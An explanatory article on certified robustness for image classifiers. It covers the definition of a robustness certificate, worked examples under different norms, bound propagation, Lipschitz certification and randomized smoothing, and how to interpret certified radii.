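# Certified robustness to adversarial attacks: what it guarantees, what it does not, and how to explain it to non-specialists

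## What does a robustness certificate state?

A robustness certificate is a proof, or a statistical guarantee, that a machine-learning model's output stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Researchers developed certificates in response to adversarial attacks, in which someone changes a model's output by deliberately altering its input, often too slightly for a person to notice. Most of the work concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "panda" or "wombat" for a photograph of an animal.

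An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, typically one brightness value for each of three colours at each pixel. It uses these numbers to compute a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose panda scores 0.90 and the runner-up, wombat, scores 0.06. Changing some pixels shifts the scores, but the prediction remains "panda" as long as the margin, which is panda's score minus the highest other score, stays above zero.

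An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported this effect in deep neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the change to a picture that most increased a network's error, and found that a barely perceptible one was enough to make the network misclassify it. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images, so the effect was not specific to one training run. A standard illustration, also used in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), is a pair of panda photographs that look identical to a person, but the network labels one a wombat.

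### Why testing with attacks fell short

A tester can check whether a defence works by running an attack program against every picture in a test set and reporting the share that the model still classifies correctly. This share is the model's empirical robustness (often called "robust accuracy" in papers), and it depends on the attack as much as on the model. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes how sensitive the figure is to the attack's settings, and notes that many models with good scores did significantly worse once researchers ran a stronger, standardised set of attacks.

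Most attack programs follow gradients. They compute whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the model's error, change the picture slightly in that direction, and repeat. A defence can block this search without removing the weakness, for instance by passing the picture through a processing step that has no usable gradient. The attack then stalls and the defence looks strong. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. Where a processing step blocked the gradient, they used a smooth approximation of that step to compute the direction of attack and left the defence unchanged. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, under the limits on the attacker that each defence's designers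 had chosen.

Designers of defences then began to report results against adaptive attacks, which are built to defeat a particular defence. Even so, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried such attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Flawed testing is partly to blame. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) points to mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets.

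Adversarial training, an empirical defence that adds adversarial examples to the training data, held up in the 2018 study. One model trained this way kept 47% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that invalidated its designers' claims. But this result could not establish whether a better attack would reduce the accuracy further. Because an attacker needs only one change that works, a defender has to show that none exists, and failed attacks cannot prove this no matter how many are tried.

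The maker of a certificate defines a set of permitted changes and proves a statement about all of them, including those that no attack program has tried. The proof does not rely on testing attacks, so a cleverer attack cannot overturn it as long as the attacker stays within the set.

### The definition, taken apart

The standard definition has barely changed in a decade. It appears in *Reluplex* (2017), which presented an early program for proving properties of neural networks, and again in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026). Write F(x) for the class that the model predicts for the input x. The model is robust at x, up to a radius r, if

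for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ r: F(x′) = F(x).

A robustness certificate is a proof, or a statistical bound, that for a particular input x and distance r, the model assigns every input within distance r of x the same class as x.

For example, a developer might certify an image classifier by randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture, takes the majority vote, and derives a radius from how one-sided the vote is. The developer uses a noise level of 0.5 (with brightness values running from 0 to 1) and 100,000 noisy copies, and accepts an error rate of 0.001, which is the chance that the procedure certifies too much. For one photograph of a panda, the result might be "panda, ℓ2 radius 1.0".

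In that result, x is this one photograph. A second photograph of the same panda needs its own certificate, and may get a smaller radius or none. F is one model with one set of internal numbers, so retraining it voids the certificate. In this example, F is the whole voting procedure, so the guarantee does not cover the network that classifies each noisy copy if that network is used alone.

Distance is measured with a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance over all input values, found by squaring each change, adding the squares and taking the square root. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The radius is the largest size of change the certificate covers, and a larger change may or may not alter the answer. The norm and radius are part of the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker can change, by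 how much, and with what knowledge. According to *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), researchers in this area mainly assume a strong attacker who knows everything about the model.

Readers most easily misread the last part, the equation F(x′) = F(x). Both sides are predictions of the model, and neither refers to what the picture shows. If the model classifies the panda as a wombat, a certificate can guarantee that it will make the same mistake on every nearby picture. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, therefore insist that the radius bounds the distance to the nearest input that changes the predicted class, which need not be the nearest adversarial example.

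Papers differ on this point. Li and colleagues count an input as verified only if every nearby input receives the *right* class. This definition makes sense for a test set with known labels. In use, nobody has the true label, so a certificate can state only that every nearby input receives the same class.

### A certificate worked by hand

For the simplest kind of model the proof takes a few lines. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds the results and an offset, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. Let the input have two values, the weights be 3 and 4, and the offset −5:

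score = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5.

For the input (3, 1), the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8. The score is positive, so the model predicts the first class. An attacker who wants the second class must lower the score by 8.

Suppose first that the attacker's change is measured in ℓ2. The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to the weights, where it drops by the length of the weight vector, √(3² + 4²) = 5, for each unit of distance. A change of size r therefore lowers the score by at most 5r. The sign cannot change as long as 5r is below 8, which gives a radius of 8/5 = 1.6. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, state the general rule that the distance to the boundary is the absolute score divided by the ℓ2 length of the weights. The radius is exact, because subtracting (0.96, 1.28), a change of size 1.6, from the input gives (2.04, −0.28),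 where the score is 0.

Under ℓ∞ the attacker may move each value by up to r. Lowering both values by r reduces the score the most, by 3r + 4r = 7r, so the radius is 8/7, or about 1.14. A third common norm, ℓ1, adds up the sizes of the separate changes. Under ℓ1 the attacker reduces the score the most by changing only the value with the larger weight, which lowers the score by 4r.

| Norm | Size of a change | Largest fall in the score at size r | Sign cannot change below |
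|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | sum of the separate changes | 4r | 2 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance | 5r | 1.6 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 7r | about 1.14 |

The model and the input are the same in all three rows. The 2 is no stronger a guarantee than the 1.14, because each radius is measured in a different norm and is meaningless unless that norm is stated. In two dimensions, the first row describes a diamond around the input, the second a circle, and the third a square. A corner of the square lies at a straight-line distance of 1.62 from the centre, just outside the circle.

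The three shapes are similar in size when an input has two values, but their sizes differ greatly when it has many. Cullen and colleagues note that in d dimensions, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r by itself covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers ℓ∞ changes of only about 0.0026 per value, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

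The same arithmetic explains much of why adversarial examples exist. Under ℓ∞, the score can fall by up to r times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, concluded that many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. They trained a linear model of this type to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the worst direction, it misclassified 99%.

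A deep network has no single set of weights that gives the steepest fall directly, so methods for real networks mostly work by computing or bounding it.

### When no certificate comes

The program that decides whether to issue a certificate is called a verifier, or certifier. It is sound if every input it certifies is robust, meaning that no perturbation within the radius changes the model's output. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every robust input. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier that rejects every input is sound. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, calls such a verifier vacuous.

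The linear example shows how a useful verifier can be sound without being complete. Suppose its programmer did not know that the steepest ℓ2 fall is 5 per unit and used the safe overestimate of 7. The verifier would then certify (3, 1) only up to a radius of 8/7, about 1.14. It would still be sound, because everything it certifies is true, but it would issue no certificate for a radius of 1.5, even though no change of that size can flip the sign.

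So a missing certificate does not prove that the input is vulnerable. When an incomplete verifier fails to certify an input, either an adversarial example exists within the radius or the method was too loose to rule one out, and the user cannot tell which. A failure to certify is evidence of a weakness only if the verifier is complete. Randomized smoothing is incomplete, and its soundness is statistical. In the panda example, the developer has accepted a 0.001 chance of issuing a certificate that overstates the model's robustness.

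A system abstains when it refuses to answer or to certify because the evidence is too weak. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes systems that run the verifier on each incoming input, return a prediction only if the check succeeds, and otherwise reject the input or hand it to a person. An attacker who cannot change the answer may still provoke refusals, which makes the system less useful.

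Three of the percentages that researchers report for a test set are easy to confuse. For example, a model might classify 80 of 100 test pictures correctly. At a chosen radius, a sound verifier certifies 50 of the 100, and the model classifies 46 of those 50 correctly. The certified ratio is 50%, the share of pictures with a certificate, whether or not the prediction is correct. The certified accuracy is 46%, the share that are both certified and correctly classified (Mangal and colleagues call it verified robust accuracy). If an attack program making changes up to the same radius fools the model on 20 of the 80 correctly classified pictures, 60 remain correct, and the empirical robustness against that attack is 60%.

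The true number of pictures that are safe from every change within the radius lies between the last two figures. It is at least 46 and at most 60, because the attack has already defeated the rest. A better attack can lower the 60, and a tighter proof can raise the 46. As a real example of the gap between plain and certified performance, Cohen and colleagues tested a smoothed classifier with noise level 0.5 on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. It classified about 57% of the pictures correctly, and about 37% both correctly and with a certificate at ℓ2 radius 1.0.

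### One input or every input

Everything so far concerns robustness at a given x, which researchers call local robustness. A local guarantee implies little about other points. For example, the linear classifier's ℓ2 radius is 1.6 at (3, 1) but 0.08 at (1, 0.6), where the score is 3 + 2.4 − 5 = 0.4.

No useful classifier can satisfy a global guarantee in the literal sense, which is that the model predicts the same class for *any* two inputs within distance r of each other. Suppose a panda photograph is blended into a wombat photograph in steps smaller than r. If the classifier classifies both photographs correctly, its prediction must change between two consecutive steps, and those two images violate the guarantee. Only a model that assigns the same class to every input satisfies the guarantee.

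Usable definitions of global robustness are therefore weaker, in different ways. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that *Reluplex* allows small differences in the model's output between neighbouring inputs. Cullen and colleagues set out another version, in which two neighbouring inputs must receive the same class unless the model abstains (declines to answer) on at least one of them. In the linear example, a model that abstains whenever the score lies between −2.5 and 2.5 satisfies this for an ℓ2 distance of 1. Two inputs with opposite answers then have scores more than 5 apart, and since the score changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, the inputs must be more than 1 apart. The model now gives no answer for the input (1, 0.6).

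Proving a global property is also harder when the verifier checks the network's behaviour case by case. A local proof covers a small neighbourhood of inputs, where many parts of the network behave in only one way, so there are fewer cases to check. A global proof must compare two copies of the network over a large range of inputs. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) put the practical limit at several hundred nodes (the network's elementary computing units) for local proofs and a few dozen for global ones. Later methods handle far larger networks, but most published certificates remain local.

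Certified accuracy summarizes many local guarantees, but it is sometimes mistaken for a global one because it describes a model with a single number. The 37% on ImageNet can be used to estimate how often new photographs of the same kind will be both correctly classified and certifiable, but only running the verifier on a particular photograph can determine whether it has a certificate.

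## How is a certificate computed?

Certifying an input requires a positive lower bound on the margin that holds everywhere within the radius. A deep network alternates linear and non-linear steps, so the direction in which the margin falls fastest and the rate at which it falls can vary from one input to the next, unlike in a linear classifier.

Researchers mostly compute certificates in one of three ways. Bound propagation tracks the range of values that each part of the network can take. Lipschitz certification uses a single limit on how fast the output can change. Randomized smoothing replaces the network with a vote among its predictions on noisy copies of the input, because the vote is easier to bound than the network.

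### Following ranges through a network

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how bound propagation works. Each neuron combines the inputs and applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

score = h₂ − 2h₁

The network predicts the first class when the score is positive. For the input (1, 0.5), h₁ is 0.5, h₂ is 1.5, and the score is 0.5. Suppose the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.1, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

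The simplest method computes, at each step, an interval that contains every possible value. The first input now lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the second between 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, and their sum lies between 1.3 and 1.7. All these values are positive, so the ReLUs do not change them. The lower bound on the score is 1.3 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.1, and the upper bound is 1.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.1. The interval [−0.1, 1.1] includes negative scores, so the verifier issues no certificate.

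Yet no input in the permitted square has a score below 0.1. The interval calculation combined the lowest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.9, with the highest h₁, which requires x₁ = 1.1. Intervals record the range of each neuron's values but not the fact that the neurons depend on the same inputs. In a deep network, the resulting looseness in the bounds builds up from layer to layer.

A verifier can avoid the mistake by carrying formulas instead of ranges. Both ReLUs receive only positive values here, so h₁ equals x₁ − x₂, h₂ equals x₁ + x₂, and the score simplifies to 3x₂ − x₁. Its lowest value in the square is 3 × 0.4 − 1.1 = 0.1, which is positive, so the verifier certifies the input. With intervals, it could certify this input only up to a radius of about 0.083. With the formula, it can do so up to 0.125, which is the exact limit because the score is 0 at (1.125, 0.375).

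### When a neuron can switch on or off

The formula was exact because neither neuron could switch off. A neuron is unstable if its input can be positive for some permitted changes and negative for others. No straight line matches a ReLU over such a range, so the verifier encloses it between two lines, one never below the ReLU and one never above it.

The same network with the input (0.4, 1) and a radius of 0.6 has one unstable neuron. The score at the input itself is 1.4. Within the radius, x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1.8 to 0.6, so h₁ may be on or off, while x₁ + x₂ ranges from 0.2 to 2.6. Intervals put the lowest score at 0.2 − 2 × 0.6 = −1.0. To improve on this, the verifier draws the line that meets the ReLU at both ends of its range:

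h₁ ≤ 0.25(x₁ − x₂) + 0.45

Substituting this into the score gives

score ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.9

and the right-hand side is lowest at (−0.2, 0.4), where it equals −0.4. The bound is much tighter than −1.0 but still does not certify the input.

CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, substitutes backwards through every layer until only one linear formula in the inputs remains. Finding the lowest value of that formula is the same calculation as for a linear classifier, and it works for ℓ2 as well as ℓ∞. The lower line for an unstable ReLU can be any line through zero with a slope α between 0 and 1. All these slopes give true bounds, but some give tighter ones, so a refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes.

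The verifier can settle the remaining doubt by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₁ is on, the score is 3x₂ − x₁, and its lowest value is 3 × 0.4 − 1.0 = 0.2. If x₁ is smaller, h₁ is zero, the score is x₁ + x₂, and its lowest value is again 0.2. The score is positive in both cases, so the verifier can certify the input.

In branch and bound, the verifier picks an unstable neuron, bounds the on and off cases separately, sets aside every case whose bound is positive, and splits the others again. Once it has split every unstable neuron, each remaining case is linear, and the verifier can answer yes or no. The method is therefore complete, but the number of cases can double with each split. Twenty unstable neurons can produce over a million cases, and a real network may have thousands of such neurons.

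No known algorithm avoids this growth in the worst case. Li and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method. Approximating the answer is also hard, because no fast verifier can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true radius for every network unless every problem in that class has a fast solution.

Branch and bound has improved through faster processing of each case and tighter bounds. In a deeper network, the condition that defines a case, such as "x₁ is at least x₂", also limits what other neurons can do, but CROWN cannot use this information. Earlier verifiers passed each case to a linear-programming solver, which can handle such conditions but is slow and hard to run on graphics processors (GPUs). *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead adds the condition to the linear formula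 with an adjustable weight, β. Every β of zero or more gives a true lower bound, so the program can search for a good value without risking a false certificate. On a standard set of small-image problems, this made branch and bound up to a thousand times as fast as the solver-based version. Stopping the search early still gives a sound bound from the cases explored so far, but the verifier is then no longer complete.

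The resulting tool, α,β-CROWN, came first among thirteen in this year's annual competition for the field (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and the winner used one with a single GPU. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a working counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong one, which discourages guessing.

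The competition's problems also indicate the scale at which these tools operate. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Each tool had 100 seconds per picture, and the pictures measured 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. The vision transformers, a newer and more complicated design, had at most 76,000 parameters. One benchmark used a network with 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allowed the attacker to change only one pixel. Without the competition's time limits, a single problem can take days.

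The bounds also depend on how the network is trained. Ordinary training produces many unstable neurons and loose bounds, so developers who want certificates often include the interval calculation in training and penalise the network when its worst-case score is poor. The network then learns weights for which simple bounds work well, but this can make it less expressive. Cohen and colleagues cite a related training method that left many of a network's weights at exactly zero.

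### A single limit on the rate of change

A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast a model's output can change as its input changes. For the linear classifier with weights 3 and 4, the constant was 5 in ℓ2. Once a developer has such a constant for a deep network, certification takes one comparison per rival class. In the form that Murray gives, the margin over each rival must be greater than

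(constant for that pair of classes) × (radius).

The constant can differ from one pair of classes to another. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph the scores panda 0.90, wombat 0.06 and badger 0.04, and that the constants are 0.7 for panda against wombat and 1.0 for panda against badger. The wombat score cannot overtake the panda score within a distance of 0.84/0.7 = 1.2, and the badger score cannot overtake it within 0.86/1.0 = 0.86. If no other class can overtake panda within a smaller distance, the certified radius is 0.86, which is the distance for badger even though wombat has the higher score.

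Finding a constant that is both valid and small is hard. The standard method computes a constant for each layer and multiplies them. If one layer can at most double the distance between two inputs and the next can at most triple it, together they can increase it at most sixfold. In ℓ2, a linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. A ReLU has a constant of 1 because it never increases the distance between two numbers.

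In the small network above, the first layer has a spectral norm of √2 and the second has one of √5, so the constant for the whole network is √10, or about 3.16. At (1, 0.5), where the score is 0.5, this gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.5/3.16, or about 0.16, which in this case is the exact distance to the nearest point where the score is zero. At (0.4, 1), where the score is 1.4, the radius is about 0.44, but the nearest such point is 0.82 away. The radius is too small here because the constant is based on the steepest slope anywhere, while around this input h₁ is off and the score changes by at most 1.41 per unit of distance.

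Multiplying the layers' constants can inflate the estimate of sensitivity far more. Suppose one layer triples the first of two values and divides the second by three, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so their joint constant is 1, but the product of their separate constants is 9. A network with ten such pairs would have a computed constant of about 3.5 billion, and its certified radii would be too small to be useful. The product generally overestimates the sensitivity of trained networks too, though less severely.

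Developers therefore build networks for which the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is close to the network's true constant. They mainly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A layer of this kind has a constant of exactly 1, and so does any stack of them, because no layer shrinks a change that another has stretched. If the whole network has a constant of 1, the margin between two classes can change by at most √2 per unit of ℓ2 distance, so a margin of 0.84 gives a certified radius of about 0.59.

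The restriction rules out many standard components. One is the convolution, a small filter that slides across the picture. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which means it merely shifts the picture. They therefore replaced convolutions with shifts, and ReLUs with a function that takes the absolute value of some entries and leaves the others unchanged. An ordinary training update would make the matrices slightly non-orthogonal, so their optimiser moves within the set of orthogonal matrices and corrects the small remaining error after each pass through the training data.

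The networks trained with this design had one to two billion parameters, while most earlier Lipschitz-based networks had no more than 32 million. Size matters because the constraints limit what a network can learn, and the earlier networks often fitted even small datasets poorly.

The constant depends only on the weights, so a developer computes it once. Each certificate then takes one run of the network and a few comparisons. Murray's certifier takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor, and he applied it to a test set of 500,000 entries. The developer has to approximate the spectral norms from above, as Murray does, because a constant that is too small can produce false certificates. Power iteration, a common algorithm, approaches the true values from below. Murray's certifier also allows for the network's rounding errors, which most proofs ignore.

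### Voting over noisy copies

Bound propagation and Lipschitz certification both need access to the network's weights and work poorly on architectures not designed for verification. Randomized smoothing only requires running the network many times. It builds a new classifier from an existing one, called the base classifier. Given a picture, the new classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to choose when random noise is added to the picture.

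The noise is Gaussian, so the amount added to each pixel value follows a bell curve centred on zero. The noise level σ is the width of that curve. At σ = 0.5, the picture looks heavily speckled, and the noise in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has a typical ℓ2 size of about 194, far larger than an adversarial change of size 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the noise "drowns out" small adversarial changes.

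A base classifier that has seen only clean pictures may do badly on noisy ones, so they trained theirs on noisy pictures. The guarantee holds however the developer trains the classifier, but poor training gives a divided vote and a small radius.

To certify the panda photograph, the developer follows these steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class, here "panda".
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for "panda". Suppose there are 99,000.
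3. Compute a lower confidence bound, p, on panda's true share of the vote.
4. Abstain if p is not above one half. Otherwise, return "panda" with an ℓ2 radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Step 3 is necessary because 100,000 copies are only a sample. The observed share is 0.99, but the share over all possible noise might be slightly lower. At the developer's accepted error rate of 0.001, the lower bound is about 0.989. Step 2 uses fresh copies so that a lucky first sample can't influence both the choice of class and the estimate of its share.

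In step 4, Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a fraction back to z. Half the curve lies below 0, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0. About 98.9% lies below 2.29, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. This supports the statement "panda, ℓ2 radius 1.0", which needs a p of just over 0.977.

| Votes for "panda" out of 100,000 | Lower bound p | Φ⁻¹(p) | Certified ℓ2 radius |
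|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 2.29 | 1.15 |
| 99,900 | 0.9987 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81 | 1.91 |

Even with a unanimous vote, the radius is capped at about 3.8σ, or 1.91 in this example, because agreement among 100,000 copies cannot rule out rare disagreement. Running a million copies would raise the cap only to about 2.17 and take ten times the computation. More noise raises the cap in proportion, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify.

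The procedure is also cautious in that it counts all the votes that did not go to "panda" as votes for one rival. If panda won 45% of the votes and dozens of other classes shared the rest, panda would be the clear winner, but the procedure would abstain. Cohen and colleagues also prove a more general formula, which uses a separate upper bound on the runner-up's share and can certify such a case.

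### Why the vote limits the attacker

When an attacker changes the picture, the cloud of noisy copies moves by the same amount and keeps its shape. The developer knows that the classifier labels at least a share p of the original cloud "panda". Nobody knows where the remaining copies lie, so the proof assumes the arrangement that helps the attacker most.

Moving the cloud makes the points ahead of it more likely and the points behind it less likely. The attacker therefore gains most if the base classifier behaves like a linear classifier, with all the non-panda points ahead, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of movement. If a share p of the cloud lies on the panda side, the boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the cloud's centre. As long as the attacker moves the centre by less than this, more than half of the cloud stays on the panda side and "panda" wins.

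After a change of size r, the worst-case share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

For the panda photograph and a change of size 1.0, this is Φ(2.29 − 2), or about 61%. For a change of size 1.15, it drops to 50%.

The same result can be read as a Lipschitz bound. Later work, which Cohen and colleagues cite, proved that Φ⁻¹ of a class's share can change by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance, whatever the base classifier is. With σ = 0.5 the constant is 2, and dividing 2.29 by 2 gives the same radius. Adding noise therefore produces a classifier whose Lipschitz constant is known without calculating it from the weights.

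No proof that uses only the vote shares can certify a larger radius, because the worst-case arrangement is a possible classifier and its answer changes just beyond the radius. Real networks usually keep their answer somewhat farther out. When Cohen and colleagues attacked certified ImageNet pictures, using a noise level of 0.25, they found a change that altered the answer for 17% of the pictures at 1.5 times the certified radius and for 53% at twice the radius. Their attack may have missed some changes, so the true percentages could be higher.

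### The certificate belongs to the voting system

The proof concerns the class that wins the vote, so the base classifier can be wrong on any particular picture without contradicting the certificate. For example, it might label the panda photograph "wombat" when no noise is added, or label it correctly but switch to "wombat" after a minute change.

The deployed system must therefore add noise and hold a vote for every picture it classifies. It can use fewer copies when it only has to name the winning class, not certify a radius. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture. But with fewer copies, the vote is more often too close to decide, and their system abstained on 12% of the pictures with 100 copies, compared with 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving a picture almost to the edge of its certified radius, where "panda" is still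 the most likely class but its lead may be so small that the system abstains.

Certification is slow. Using 100,000 copies of each picture, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a small picture and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet picture. At that rate, one machine would need about two months to certify the 50,000 pictures commonly used to test ImageNet models. Cohen and colleagues certified a sample of 500.

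### Choosing between the methods

When Li and colleagues compared the methods, only smoothing worked at the scale of ImageNet. LipNeXt has since brought Lipschitz certificates to that scale, with a proof instead of a statistical guarantee, but it requires a network built for the purpose. Smoothing remains the option for a large model already designed for other purposes, though its base classifier must still handle noisy inputs. For a small network and ℓ∞ changes, branch and bound can resolve cases that the other methods cannot.

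| Method | Type of guarantee | Usual norm | Model size | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval and linear bounds | proof, incomplete | mostly ℓ∞ | up to millions of parameters | intervals cost about two runs of the network; linear bounds cost more |
| Branch and bound | proof, complete given enough time | mostly ℓ∞ | mostly up to a few million parameters in competition image problems | seconds to days |
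| Lipschitz certification | proof, incomplete | mostly ℓ2 | up to 2 billion parameters, in purpose-built networks | one run of the network and a few comparisons |
| Randomized smoothing | statistical, incomplete | ℓ2 with Gaussian noise | any model that is cheap enough to run many times | about 100,000 runs; 15 to 110 seconds in the 2019 tests |

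## How large are certified radii, and how many predictions receive one?

A certified radius, such as 0.5 or 36/255, is easier to understand when translated into changes to a picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step on the usual brightness scale is 1/255. Changing n values by k steps each therefore makes a change of ℓ2 size k√n/255.

A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values. An attacker who spreads a change of ℓ2 size 0.5 evenly across them can alter each by only a third of one level. Ordinary image files store whole levels, so a more realistic attacker might alter about 16,000 values by one level each and leave the rest unchanged. The table gives the equivalent changes for a radius of 1.0 and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, with 3,072 values per picture.

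| Permitted change | 224×224 photograph, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 224×224 photograph, ℓ2 radius 1.0 | CIFAR-10 picture, ℓ2 radius 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value equally | 0.33 levels | 0.66 levels | 0.65 levels |
| Values altered by 1 level | about 16,000 (11%) | about 65,000 (43%) | 1,296 (42%) |
| Values altered by 10 levels | 162 | 650 | 12 |
| One value alone | 127 levels | 255 levels | 36 levels |

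The panda certificate has a radius of 1.0, so it covers a change in one value from darkest to brightest. It does not cover a single black pixel turning white, which changes three values and has an ℓ2 size of √3, or about 1.73. It also does not cover a faint change to the whole photograph, such as altering every value by 4 levels, which is hard to see but has an ℓ2 size of 6.1. Cullen and colleagues also note that current certificates are often too small to rule out imperceptible attacks.

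The last two columns allow almost the same change per value, although one radius is seven times the other. The ℓ2 size of a visible change grows with resolution. For example, enlarging a 56 by 56 picture to 224 by 224 by repeating its pixels makes the ℓ2 size of any change to it four times as large. With smoothing, the developer can partly compensate by adding more noise, which allows larger radii. Cohen and colleagues point out that a high-resolution picture stays recognisable under more noise.

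### Converting a radius to another norm

An attacker does not have to respect the norm that the developer chose. Cullen and colleagues give a general rule for what remains of a guarantee when the attacker uses a different one. For inputs with d values, an ℓp certificate of radius r covers changes measured in ℓq up to

r × min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p)),

where 1/∞ counts as zero. Going from ℓ2 to ℓ∞, the factor is the 1/√d given earlier, which is 1/388 for the large photograph but 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 picture.

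Converting an ℓ∞ radius to ℓ2 leaves the number unchanged, but loses just as much as the reverse conversion. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius 4/255 covers changing every value by 4 levels, a change with an ℓ2 size of 6.1. The converted ℓ2 radius is only 4/255, or 0.016, because changing a single value by 5 levels falls outside the original certificate. An ℓ2 ball contains large changes to a few values, while an ℓ∞ cube contains small changes to all of them, so neither shape fits well inside the other. The guarantee ends at the converted radius, but an attack beyond it may still fail.

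For large photographs, converting an ℓ2 certificate into an ℓ∞ one is close to useless. Covering ℓ∞ changes of 4 levels requires an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, but the running example can certify at most 1.91, even with a unanimous vote. Raising the noise level from 0.5 to about 1.6 would just allow a radius of 6.1 with a unanimous vote. But at a noise level of only 1.0, Cohen and colleagues' classifier got fewer than half of the unaltered photographs right.

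Converting ℓ2 radii to ℓ∞ radii works better on small images. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ change of 2/255 has an ℓ2 size of at most 0.43, which smoothing can certify. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes earlier work that obtained state-of-the-art ℓ∞ certificates by converting smoothing's ℓ2 radii this way.

### Comparing a radius with the data

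Even in the right norm, a radius alone is not enough to judge how much protection it gives. In an example from Cullen and colleagues, a distance of 2 from the certified input might include every other sample in one dataset and none in another. They ask researchers to report radii together with information about how the data are spread.

A certified radius is best compared with the distance to real inputs of other classes, because that distance limits how large the radius can be. If a model gives two inputs different classes, their certified regions cannot overlap, since an input in both would have two predictions. The two radii can therefore add up to no more than the distance between the inputs. If two CIFAR-10 pictures, a cat and a truck, differ by 50 levels on every value, they are 10.9 apart, and even a perfect classifier could not have a radius above 5.4 at both. A radius of 36/255,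 or 0.14, is about 1/77 of that distance. In a dataset where different classes were only 0.3 apart, the same radius would be close to the best possible.

### Results with a proof: Lipschitz networks

LipNeXt, the billion-parameter design introduced above, has the best published results of the ℓ2-certified networks that Hu and colleagues compared. Its best CIFAR-10 model, with 512 million parameters, classifies 92.7% of the unaltered test pictures correctly. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at ℓ2 radius 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. The largest of these radii would let an attacker change every value by just under 2 levels.

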